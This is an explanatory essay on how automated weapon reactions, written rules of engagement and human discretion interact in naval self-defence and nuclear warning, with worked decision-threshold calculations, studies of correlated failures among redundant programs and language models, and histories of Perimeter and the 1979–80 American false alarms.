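# Fast automated reaction and written rules in security and crisis decisions

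## Automated reaction, written rules and where they conflict

Automated systems in warfare and emergency management can respond to a threat within seconds, faster than a person can read a message and answer it. A navy or civil protection agency that uses such a system must decide how much of the response to leave to the machine and how much to set out in writing in advance. This is only partly a choice between speed and rules, although debate often treats it as one. The defence of warships against missiles, where automatic weapons have been in service for decades, shows why.

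### Less than a minute

A US Navy training text, *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, puts the time between detecting an anti-ship cruise missile and engaging it at less than a minute. Slower missiles fly just below the speed of sound, while faster ones fly at twice the speed of sound or more, covering some 40 kilometres in a minute. Bath (2020), in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems*, divides the ship's work into detecting (sensors find and track the object), controlling (the system and its crew identify it and decide whether to engage) and engaging (weapons are assigned a time to fire, and fire). Ousborne's 1993 paper, *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats*, defines reaction time as the time from detection to missile launch. Identification and authorisation must fit within this time, and the defending missile then needs more time to reach its target.

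Detection alone takes up part of the minute. A radar echo may come from waves or from the coast behind the target, so tracking software waits for several echoes before it reports an object. Many surveillance systems require four echoes in seven looks, according to *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001). That is too slow close to the ship, so for self-defence the engineers added shortcuts that need only one to three echoes. A single echo is enough if it shows an object closing at high speed with little time left to impact.

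Identification comes next, and it follows rules called "doctrine". In a ship's combat system, Bath explains, doctrine is a collection of rules that define how the system responds to sensor information. The word more usually means the guidance that armed forces teach their officers. Identification doctrine specifies which further evidence the system needs before a target counts as identified.

On authorisation and firing, Whitely (2001), in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, retells a fictional story from a planning document about a night attack on three amphibious ships. Earlier in the evening, the watch officers had entered each ship's self-defence doctrine, following their commander's instructions. An aircraft then leaves the dense civilian traffic. Its label changes from "unknown, assumed friendly" to "unknown, assumed hostile", and to "positive hostile" once missiles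 separate from it. The self-defence system alerts the officers, who evaluate the targets, engage them in semi-automatic mode and switch to full automatic for the last kills. One ship outside the data network survives because its system launches a missile by itself. The action lasts less than five minutes. Because the story is fictional and Whitely's laboratory helped to design the system, it is good evidence of what the designers intended but not of how well the system performs.

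### Who decides, and when

The lone ship's launch was an automated reaction, an action that a machine starts when its inputs meet some condition, without a person deciding that particular case. The officers had earlier typed in a codified rule, an instruction written before the event that specifies who or what may act, on which evidence and within which limits. Rules of engagement, the military orders that govern when, against what and how a force may use its weapons, are also codified rules. Pre-authorisation is permission given in advance for a defined class of actions, so that nobody has to ask at the time. Discretion is the freedom of a person on the spot to judge the case and depart from the usual response.

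How much discretion survives depends on where the person sits. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop the machine. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches these phrases, roughly, to the Pentagon's own categories:

| Pentagon category | What the person does | Nearest common phrase |
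|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target, or a specific group of targets | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches while the weapon selects and engages, and can intervene | On the loop |
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then needs no further intervention | Neither |

The match is inexact because a person can approve a group of targets without approving each strike. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, describes an air-dropped dispenser that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle. The Pentagon classes such weapons as semi-autonomous because a human chose the target group. Definitions of "autonomous" also differ. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, reserves the word for systems that learn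 and adapt, but Work's autonomous weapons include a 1979 sea mine that listened for submarines and released a torpedo. Systems that learn and simpler ones like this mine both produce automated reactions.

A decision can be fast or slow and can follow rules or not, which gives four combinations. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a warship's last defence, is fast and rule-bound. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) lists detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment as functions the Phalanx performs automatically.

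A destroyer captain in the Red Sea in early 2024 made decisions quickly and at their own discretion. According to officers in a CBS broadcast, transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*, ballistic missiles fired by the Houthis, the militia that controls part of Yemen, came into view one to two minutes away. The captain then had 9 to 15 seconds to choose a response.

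Joint targeting, the official procedure US forces use to decide what to fire at, is rule-bound and comparatively slow, though that may change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported that a revision approved in April 2026 describes a future move from humans starting actions to "AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

President Trump's response to Iran in June 2019, recounted in The Forge, was slow and discretionary. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, he ordered a retaliatory strike, then cancelled it less than an hour before it was due over concerns about escalation and proportionality.

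### Speed that comes from rules

A conventional automatic defence depends on rules for its speed. Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that the close-in gun exists for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". It can respond that fast only because somebody decided earlier what would count as a threat. Ousborne made the same point about the whole ship in 1993. Near a foreign coast, with civilian traffic all around and complicated rules of engagement, operators need to tailor the system in advance with "preestablished doctrine" because they cannot expect to work out a response in real time.

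People still make the judgement, but they make it earlier, when they have time to think and do not yet have the facts of the case. Even the Red Sea captain relied on a judgement made in advance. Nobody can consult a headquarters in nine seconds, so permission to shoot has to exist already, and the captain uses discretion within its limits.

Writing a decision down in advance works best when the cases are similar. Work observes that the United States has pursued autonomous weapons "only for rigidly prescribed situations", and the submarine mine is a clear example. It lay in deep water, where there were no civilian objects, and was set to respond to one type of acoustic signature and not to surface ships. Friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. A short rule was enough because so little was left to judge. Few crises are this simple, and a written rule has to cover more cases when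 other traffic is present.

### Where they do conflict

Fast reaction can conflict with written rules when a check takes time, the rule does not fit the case, nobody wrote down the criteria, or there is no longer any chance to stop.

The software also needs a check. Thomas and colleagues describe two conflicting requirements. The system must show threatening tracks "at the earliest possible moment", yet the average time between false engagements must be "many, many years". Their solution gives each track a quality score based on how cluttered the radar picture is around it. If the score is high enough and the track meets the criteria for automatic self-defence, the system engages at once. If the score is too low, the system waits for further echoes and recalculates with each one, so only doubtful tracks are delayed.

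Rules written for people are seldom so finely graded. In Whitely's story, the commander's rules of engagement are highly restrictive to avoid sparking hostilities in a tense region, which drastically reduces the ships' room to respond. Whether a check is worth the delay depends on how much harm could come from an error and how much from waiting. Written rules can take the risk of waiting into account. Under a September 2026 Pentagon memo, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems. The memo speeds up equipment approvals but doesn't change the rules for operational use.

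A poor fit between rule and case is harder to prevent through design. In a hypothetical published by Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Pentagon's definition of a target group does not make clear whether the swarm may now hunt individual tanks across the area. A person at the scene might see that the original approval no longer applied. A machine that matches shapes to a description would continue the attack, and its speed would make the doubtful strikes happen sooner.

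Opponents can deliberately create situations that a fixed rule does not fit, and if they work out the rule, they know exactly what to avoid. Ousborne describes how designers make missiles fly above or below the heights that a ship's sensors and weapons cover, and Whitely notes that an attacker can hide in local air traffic.

A learned system's criteria may not be written down anywhere, because the system derives them from training examples. By contrast, an officer can read the doctrine in a ship's self-defence system, because officers entered it. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, worries about software that searches imagery and presents a commander with a single best target, so that the commander never sees the alternatives. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when available evidence shows it to be wrong, in which the commander can see the alternatives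 but gives them too little weight.

Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, saw a small example of this in an exercise. An AI system monitoring a hotel's cameras lost track of a role-player who left by a side exit, head lowered and wearing a simple disguise. The system had ranked that camera's feed below others with more confident matches. An analyst who rewound the footage recognised the person's gait. Nobody had written a rule to ignore people with lowered heads. Talbert presents the episode as an illustration, not proof, and one exercise cannot show how often this happens. But it shows why a written limit on what a force may attack gives only partial control if unwritten criteria have already determined which targets people consider.

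Pre-authorisation means that nobody has to ask permission, and sometimes it also means that nobody can intervene. Crews of Patriot and Aegis, the US Army's and Navy's main air-defence systems, can override the automatic mode and quickly return to human control, which Work considers especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. Operators could not take back control of the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which was developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and destroy any target that matched its library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders judged the risk of unintended engagements too high, especially in wider or longer searches. A data link to an operator would have solved the problem, but it would have added cost and given an enemy a new weakness to attack.

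A written rule can also preserve the chance to stop an automated reaction. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which appears in ETO's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires confidence that a weapon will complete its engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from its operator.

### Rules for the machine and rules for its operators

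That requirement governs the weapon. Others apply to the people around it, and the two kinds fail in different ways. Another Navy training text, *Detect to Engage Sequence*, describes both. At two in the morning, the ship's equipment detects a radar emission, compares it with the values in its memory and displays a warning. The officer on watch then notifies the captain. The equipment makes the comparison the same way every time, even when the stored values are misleading. The officer, who is required to tell the captain, may be slow or may see a reason to do something else first.

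The same hardware can therefore operate under different levels of human control. Just Security discusses the Altius, a drone that can carry out an entire mission by itself and that its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive instead described an operator in the loop, who must make the final call after the drone identifies a potential target. Design and operating procedure together make a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. To the extent that the restriction is procedural, a commander could lift it by order without modifying the drone. US policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

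Rules for operators can also stop working while everyone formally obeys them. Talbert counts "The AI already checked that" among the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. An operator who thinks this way still approves each strike but has stopped examining the target.

### What to ask of the evidence

Experiments, war games, accident inquiries and field reports all provide evidence on these conflicts, but they measure different things, and the first difference to check is which errors they count. The errors can be false alarms, which means acting on a threat that does not exist, or misses, which means failing to act on a real one. The "many, many years" that Thomas and colleagues require is a limit on false alarms only, so a system could meet it by never firing.

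Actions differ in how far they can be reversed. Trump could cancel the 2019 strike late because US forces had not yet carried it out. Talbert accepts machine speed for missile defence, where survival depends on seconds, but wants deliberate friction before strategic strikes. The Forge argues that an adversary may read a malfunction as a deliberate attack, so even a small technical fault may have irreversible effects.

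An enemy may also learn the threshold that triggers a response and stay just below it. Storms and equipment failures do not adapt in this way, so a rule that performs well against them has not been tested against deliberate evasion.

The last issue is accountability, which means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision and bear its consequences. If the swarm goes after the scattered tanks and breaks the law of armed conflict in doing so, it is unclear, according to Just Security, whether or how the commander who approved the original formation as a target would be responsible.

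## When a check is worth the delay

A ship's self-defence system can wait for another radar echo before firing, which reduces the risk of a false alarm but leaves less time to respond. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, can help determine when the delay is worthwhile if someone can estimate the chance of a real attack and the harm from each kind of error. Those estimates are often poor, but the calculation is still useful because it shows which quantities most affect the decision.

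### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that a threat is real, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C_false and holding back costs p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for firing is a 50% probability that the object is a threat. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/21, or 4.8%, and a commander who accepts that ratio should sometimes fire at an object that is probably harmless. Similarly, Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

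Doctors use the same threshold to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. The benefit in air defence should also be net. An interceptor that works half the time prevents only half the loss from a real missile, so the commander should enter only half of C_miss. In the 20-to-1 case, this raises the threshold from 4.8% to 9.1%.

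Costs are easy to get wrong. Elkan found an error in a well-known set of German loan data, which assigned a cost of one unit to refusing a customer who would have repaid and no cost to refusing one who would have defaulted. The bank's cash position is the same after either refusal. A navy would make a similar mistake if it included the price of an interceptor in the cost of a false alarm but not in the cost of a correct shot. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same thing in both the probability and the cost. An officer would do this by defining a threat as a missile that will hit the ship, then reducing the cost of missing a threat because many missiles fail to hit.

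### One alarm and two

Suppose that attacks are real in 1 of every 1,000 readings. This is the base rate, the frequency of attacks before anyone looks at the sensor. The sensor catches 99% of real attacks and also raises an alarm on 1% of harmless readings. In 100,000 readings there are 100 attacks, of which the sensor catches 99. The other 99,900 readings are harmless, and the sensor raises an alarm on 999 of them. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

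99 / (99 + 999) = 9.0%.

Ten alarms out of eleven are false, despite the sensor's accuracy, because harmless readings so greatly outnumber attacks.

Software can hide the effect of a low base rate. If engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and harmless readings, it will report 99% confidence after the same alarm. Elkan proves a formula for converting this estimate to a different base rate, assuming that attacks and harmless readings each look the same in the field as in training. In odds, the conversion here is to multiply the training-set odds of 99 to 1 by the field odds of 1 to 999, which gives 99 to 999, or 9.0% again.

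When a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, a 9.0% chance that the alarm is real is above the 4.8% threshold, so firing is better than ignoring the alarm. But if the interceptor works only half the time, or if the commander weighs the harm of a false alarm twice as heavily, the threshold rises to 9.1% and the same alarm no longer justifies firing.

The commander can also wait for a second sensor. If it has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, it confirms 98.01 of the 99 attacks and 9.99 of the 999 false alarms, so the probability after two alarms is

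98.01 / (98.01 + 9.99) = 91%.

Now suppose that half of the false alarms have a cause that also fools the second sensor, such as a flock of birds that both radars register as a missile. The second sensor then repeats 499.5 of the false alarms with certainty, and about 5 of the others by chance:

98.01 / (98.01 + 504.5) = 16%.

The table shows each policy's total loss over the 1,098 alarms, assuming the wait itself causes none. A false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 20.

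| | Fire at first alarm | Wait for independent check | Wait for check with shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless objects fired on | 999 | 10 | 504 |
| Real attacks the second sensor fails to confirm | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total cost | 999 | 30 | 524 |

The delay adds to the cost of waiting. If it forfeits the response in a share f of real attacks, it turns that share of the 98.01 confirmed attacks into misses. At 20 units each, this adds 1,960 × f. With an independent check, waiting is cheaper as long as

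30 + 1,960 × f < 999, so f must be below about 49%.

With the shared fault, the condition is

524 + 1,960 × f < 999, so f must be below about 24%.

The shared fault therefore halves the losses from delay that a commander should tolerate for the sake of the check.

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out the general form of this choice for doctors. A doctor should do nothing if the probability of disease is below one threshold and treat without testing if it is above a second. The test is worth its risks only in between. By their method, the independent check here is worthwhile at any probability from 0.05% to 83% if waiting for it loses nothing. If the wait loses a quarter of responses, the upper limit drops to 16%. If it loses half, the limit drops to 8.9%, just under the 9.0% probability after one alarm, so the commander should fire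 at once.

The answer is very different if acting on a false alarm is 100 times as bad as a miss, as it might be when the response is a nuclear strike, or when the suspected threat is a small drone and the target may be an airliner. The threshold for acting is then 100/101, or about 99%. Two independent alarms raise the probability of a real threat to only 91%, so a second check cannot change the decision unless there is time for a third. A third independent alarm would raise the probability to 99.9%. If every new sensor has the shared fault, the probability stays at 16% after a third or fourth alarm.

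### Gathering evidence against a deadline

A real system may take many readings, and after each one it must either decide or look again. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gives the basic method. After each reading, the tester divides the probability of all the readings so far if the threat is real by their probability if it is not. The tester accepts that the threat is real if this ratio is above an upper limit, dismisses the threat if it is below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another reading. The tester sets both limits in advance, based on acceptable error rates. In the worked example, each alarm multiplies the ratio by 99 and each clear reading divides it by 99, so an alarm followed by a clear reading returns the ratio to its starting value.

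Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests with error rates at least as low. It saves time by ending early on easy cases. The ship's tracking software similarly delays only doubtful tracks.

Wald's limits stay fixed however long the test runs, which suits factory inspection better than a decision about an approaching missile. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, added a deadline whose timing can be uncertain. Their decision-maker is penalised for every unit of time, for a wrong answer and for running out of time. They prove that the best limits move towards each other and eventually meet, which means accepting weaker evidence as time runs short. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026)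 contains a related proof that a higher penalty for delay brings the alarm forward, while a higher penalty for taking readings narrows the range of probabilities in which it is worth taking another reading.

These results depend on how delay causes harm. If the deadline is fixed and known, and nothing is lost before it, waiting does no harm. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) shows that for measurements with normally distributed errors, the test most likely to detect a real effect by such a deadline always uses all the available time before reporting one. Frazier and Yu mention another exception. If overrunning the deadline does less harm than a guess would, the range in which to keep looking may widen as time passes. This exception is unlikely to apply to a ship that will be hit if it overruns the deadline.

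Air defence also differs from Frazier and Yu's model in that only a real missile imposes a deadline. Operators can watch a flock of birds all night at no risk. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) analyses a closer case, in which an observer must judge whether a reward is worth claiming before it disappears, and the time of its disappearance depends on its value. Under such a deadline, the passage of time is evidence. If a real missile would have arrived by now, its absence lowers the probability that there ever was one.

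The theory therefore suggests that a commander should estimate the last moment at which a response would still succeed and gather evidence until shortly before it. The less certain the estimate is, the larger the safety margin should be.

### Checks that fail together

The 16% in the example assumes that half of the false alarms would fool both sensors. How often separate checks really fail together has to be measured by experiment, and the best-known experiment used a missile-defence program. In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported on 27 students at two universities who had each written the program without consulting the others. The program read simulated radar echoes and determined whether to launch an interceptor. Engineers had hoped that several separately written versions of a program could run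 side by side and outvote any one that went wrong.

Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of cases. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. Four students had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. Others had checked for only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. The students had made mistakes at the same difficult places without copying from each other.

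In the experiment, a failure meant an error in any of 241 outputs. Only one of those outputs was the launch decision, so there must have been fewer wrong launches than failures. The longest program had 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other applications.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The 48 programs that passed the entry test failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification, which Knight and Leveson had thought an unlikely cause of the failures in their own experiment. A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million cases, while a majority vote among three failed on 131.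 If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on fewer than one. A second opinion can therefore be well worth having even when it reduces errors much less than multiplying the error rates would predict.

Language models have the same problem when one serves as a check on another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

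Adding more models does not necessarily solve this. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that pooling the estimates of 15 small models barely reduced the bias they had in common, whereas independent biases would have shrunk to about a quarter of their size. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of them.

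None of these studies involved sensors facing a live threat, so they cannot supply the missing figure for the worked example. But they are evidence against assuming that two checks are independent merely because they come from different suppliers. Knight and Leveson recommend learning from hardware engineers, who look for ways duplicate parts could fail together and change the design to prevent those failures.

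Designers must also decide what happens when two checks disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system around Gothenburg that ran two separate programs and turned the signals red, stopping the trains, if their results differed. A warship has no such safe default, because holding fire is safe only if the threat isn't real.

### Rules, standards and rare crises

People can't do this arithmetic while a missile is in flight, so they have to do it beforehand. DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, propose that software list the options and estimate the probability of each outcome, while commanders set the values in advance. A commander might give 1,000 points to the destruction of an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to the loss of a fighter. If those numbers reflect the commander's actual preferences, sinking one carrier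 without loss should be as good as sinking two and losing two fighters. The software can then apply the values at machine speed, and the person who set them remains responsible for them.

The three Air Force officers believe this would reflect a leader's values better than "even the most carefully crafted rules of engagement". They don't test the claim, and there is reason for caution because doubling the penalty for a single outcome reversed the decision in the worked example. Few commanders could say with confidence whether a miss is 10 or 20 times as bad as a mistaken shot.

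Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) addresses the broader question of how much to settle in advance. It distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers fix before anyone acts, from standards, whose content courts determine afterwards when they apply them. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. A rule usually takes more effort to write than a standard, because someone must work out the right answer beforehand, but less effort to use, because each driver and court doesn't have to work it out again. Rules are therefore more worthwhile where cases are frequent and alike, since the effort of writing one is spread over many uses.

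The worked example gives some idea of how often alarms must occur to justify a written rule. Suppose crews wait for the independent check and lose further time discussing what to do, and a written rule would cut the share of forfeited responses by ten percentage points. Over 1,098 alarms, the rule would save 9.8 responses, a benefit equivalent to avoiding 196 false alarms, or about 0.18 per alarm. If drafting the rule and training people to follow it were as burdensome as 100 false alarms, the benefit would outweigh that burden after about 560 alarms. That would take about a year and a half at one alarm a day, or about 560 years at one a year.

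Written rules can still be worthwhile for rare crises, because the result depends on the stakes as well as the frequency. If the harm from a single false alarm is as great as the whole burden of drafting the rule, which is easy to imagine when it means shooting down an airliner, six alarms are enough to justify writing it. And in a crisis that leaves only seconds, working out a standard on the spot may mean losing the ship.

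It is harder to write rules for crises that vary than for crises that are rare. A rule written for one kind of crisis may give the wrong instruction in the next. Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate question from whether lawmakers fix its content in advance. A simple rule covers some cases it should leave out and misses others it should cover. A more detailed rule makes fewer of these errors, but its drafters must work out every extra branch, including those for crises that never happen. When crises have little in common, it makes more sense to write rules for the parts that recur, such as who decides if the captain is out of contact and how long to wait for a second source, and to let people use discretion in judging an opponent's intentions.

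Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards applies only partly to a firing decision. A court can decide after the event what a standard required and still award compensation or impose a penalty. An inquiry into a mistaken launch can do the same, but its findings come too late for the crew, who had a few seconds to guess what the inquiry would later judge reasonable.

### Unknown odds and deliberate deception

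All these calculations start from probabilities that nobody knows. There have been few missile battles at sea, and a base rate from peacetime patrols is a poor guide to the first night of a war. An enemy can also change the error rates. Decoys raise the number of false alarms, and missiles that fly below the radar's coverage lower the share of attacks it detects. If the enemy can feed the same false picture to both sensors, every false alarm appears on both, and a second alarm leaves the chance of attack at 8.9%, the same as after the first.

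A decision often doesn't need exact odds. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, one alarm from the example's sensor justifies firing rather than doing nothing whenever more than about 1 reading in 2,000 is an attack. The officer therefore doesn't need to know where the true figure lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The uncertainty matters if the figure could be as low as 1 in 10,000, because one alarm would then mean only a 1% chance of attack. If a false alarm is instead 100 times as bad as a miss, two independent alarms fall just short of justifying firing, even if attacks are ten times as common as the example assumes.

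Planners can therefore run the calculation over the whole range of plausible values and look for a rule that works well for all of them. Similarly, statisticians facing an adversary assume that the opponent will choose the most damaging inputs it can, and they judge a test by how well it performs against them.

An officer who fires after one alarm without estimating the probability has still, in effect, judged that it is above the threshold, but has left no figures for others to examine or correct.

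A range of values can cover an unknown base rate, but not an enemy trick that none of the planners has thought of. If there is time, it is better to guard against such tricks by consulting a second source that the enemy would have to deceive by a different method, such as a heat sensor or a lookout alongside the radar.

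## Automatic retaliation and nuclear false alarms

The freedom to hold fire helps a warship's captain, but it can weaken nuclear deterrence. A government threatens retaliation to prevent an attack. Once the attack has happened, retaliating will not bring back its cities, so an enemy may expect it to hesitate and decide to strike. A machine that retaliates without human approval removes that hesitation, but it also removes the last chance for someone to notice that the attack is not real.

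### The value of having no choice

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people can gain by giving up options. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, he argued that a threat is easier to believe if whoever makes it can no longer back out (Schelling, 1980). Nuclear threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would ruin both sides. Schelling's solution was "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government creates a situation that might escalate beyond its control instead of threatening to start a war on purpose.

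Suppose an opponent would gain 10 units by seizing a territory, the defender would lose 20, and each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. A threat of certain war isn't credible, because the defender would lose 50 times what the territory is worth to it by carrying out the threat. But a crisis with a 1.5% chance of ending in war gives each side an expected loss of 15. That is more than the opponent would gain and less than the defender would lose with the territory, so the defender can credibly run the risk and the opponent should stay out. An automatic weapon can create such a risk. Schelling's case for such a weapon is theoretical, although survey experiments have since tested whether automation makes a threat more believable.

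Automatic retaliation can also still happen after the people who ordered it are dead. If an enemy could prevent a response by killing a few leaders and cutting their communications, it would have a reason to strike first, and a system that needs no further orders removes that reason.

The example includes only wars that follow a real provocation. If the mechanism also fires by mistake once every 50 years on average, each side loses an average of 20 units a year from these mistakes, as much as it would from losing the territory every year.

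### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built such a system, called Perimeter, in the 1980s. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes it largely to Soviet fear of an American strike on the leadership and its control systems. The fullest public account is *The Dead Hand*, a 2009 history by the journalist David Hoffman, which relies on interviews and private papers because Russia has not released the official records.

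In Hoffman's account, the high command would start the sequence by switching Perimeter on during a crisis, which gave conditional permission to launch. The system then checked whether its links to the leadership still worked, and took no further action if they did. If the links had failed, it checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation. Authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker only when all these conditions were met. They could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the missiles still in their silos.

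The permission was therefore a codified rule, and most of the checks were automated, but a person still had to act before anything was launched. Hoffman reports that the designers also considered a version without a crew and that Soviet leaders rejected it. It is unclear how much discretion the bunker crew had. Officers who had lost contact with their superiors and saw signs of nuclear explosions on their instruments might have treated the last step as a formality. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who studied Soviet nuclear command, was uneasy about combining so much automation with so few people.

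Perimeter was nevertheless more cautious in one respect than a leader who fires on radar evidence alone, because it could launch only after explosions. Veterans of the programme told the journalist Nicholas Thompson in 2009 that it was meant to restrain hasty leaders. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if Moscow is destroyed can wait to see whether a warning is false. This benefit is plausible, but the claim comes from people who helped to build the system, and no known crisis has tested it.

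Perimeter was flawed as a deterrent because the Soviet government kept it secret, and a commitment cannot influence an enemy that has never heard of it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service.

### Fear of being second

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands, in order to use missiles that the attack might destroy. This leaves little time to decide. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, gives a flight time of about 30 minutes for land-based missiles between the Soviet Union and the United States. Missiles from submarines could arrive sooner and destroy much of the radar network and many command posts. Robert Gates, a White House official at the time and later defence secretary, wrote that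 the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

Such a deadline makes each side more afraid of the other's fear. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether this could create a "multiplier" effect, in which each side becomes more likely to attack because it expects the other to be afraid. A simplified version shows how that would work. Suppose each side has a 1% chance of attacking by mistake in a crisis, and each adds to this half of the chance it sees in the other. The chance x for each side is then

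x = 1% + 0.5x, so x = 2%.

If each side adds nine tenths of the other's chance to its own, x rises to 10%. Launch on warning raises x because a side that must fire early acts on weaker evidence, and its rival knows this.

Whether real governments reason like this is harder to establish. In November 1983, NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for an attack. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2014) include first-hand evidence of Soviet concern about an American threat. They also include a memo in which the CIA's acting director suggested that Soviet leaders might be using international tension to mobilise their own population, and both explanations could be partly true.

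### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

American warning procedures required evidence of two different kinds. Satellites looked for the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then looked for the missile itself. Data went to four command posts, including those of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which assessed the threat, and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. When the data were threatening or ambiguous, duty officers opened a telephone conference. There were three levels, and Hart and Goldwater counted how often officers used each in the 18 months to June 1980:

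| Conference | Who took part | Times called |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 for routine events, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | Also senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 |

At least one of the four threat assessments involved no faulty equipment. In March 1980 the sensors correctly detected a Soviet training launch, but the range of possible paths for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, reported this to the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

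The most alarming false warning came on 9 November 1979, when a simulated attack used for testing got into NORAD's live warning system. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the warning appeared in several command centres, so it didn't look like a local fault. But NORAD's computer was sending them all the same picture, so their agreement was not additional evidence of an attack.

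In a memo forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD's screens had falsely shown more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, who received some sensor data directly, saw inconsistencies. Satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, and nobody convened the conference that would have included the president. Meanwhile, ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board.

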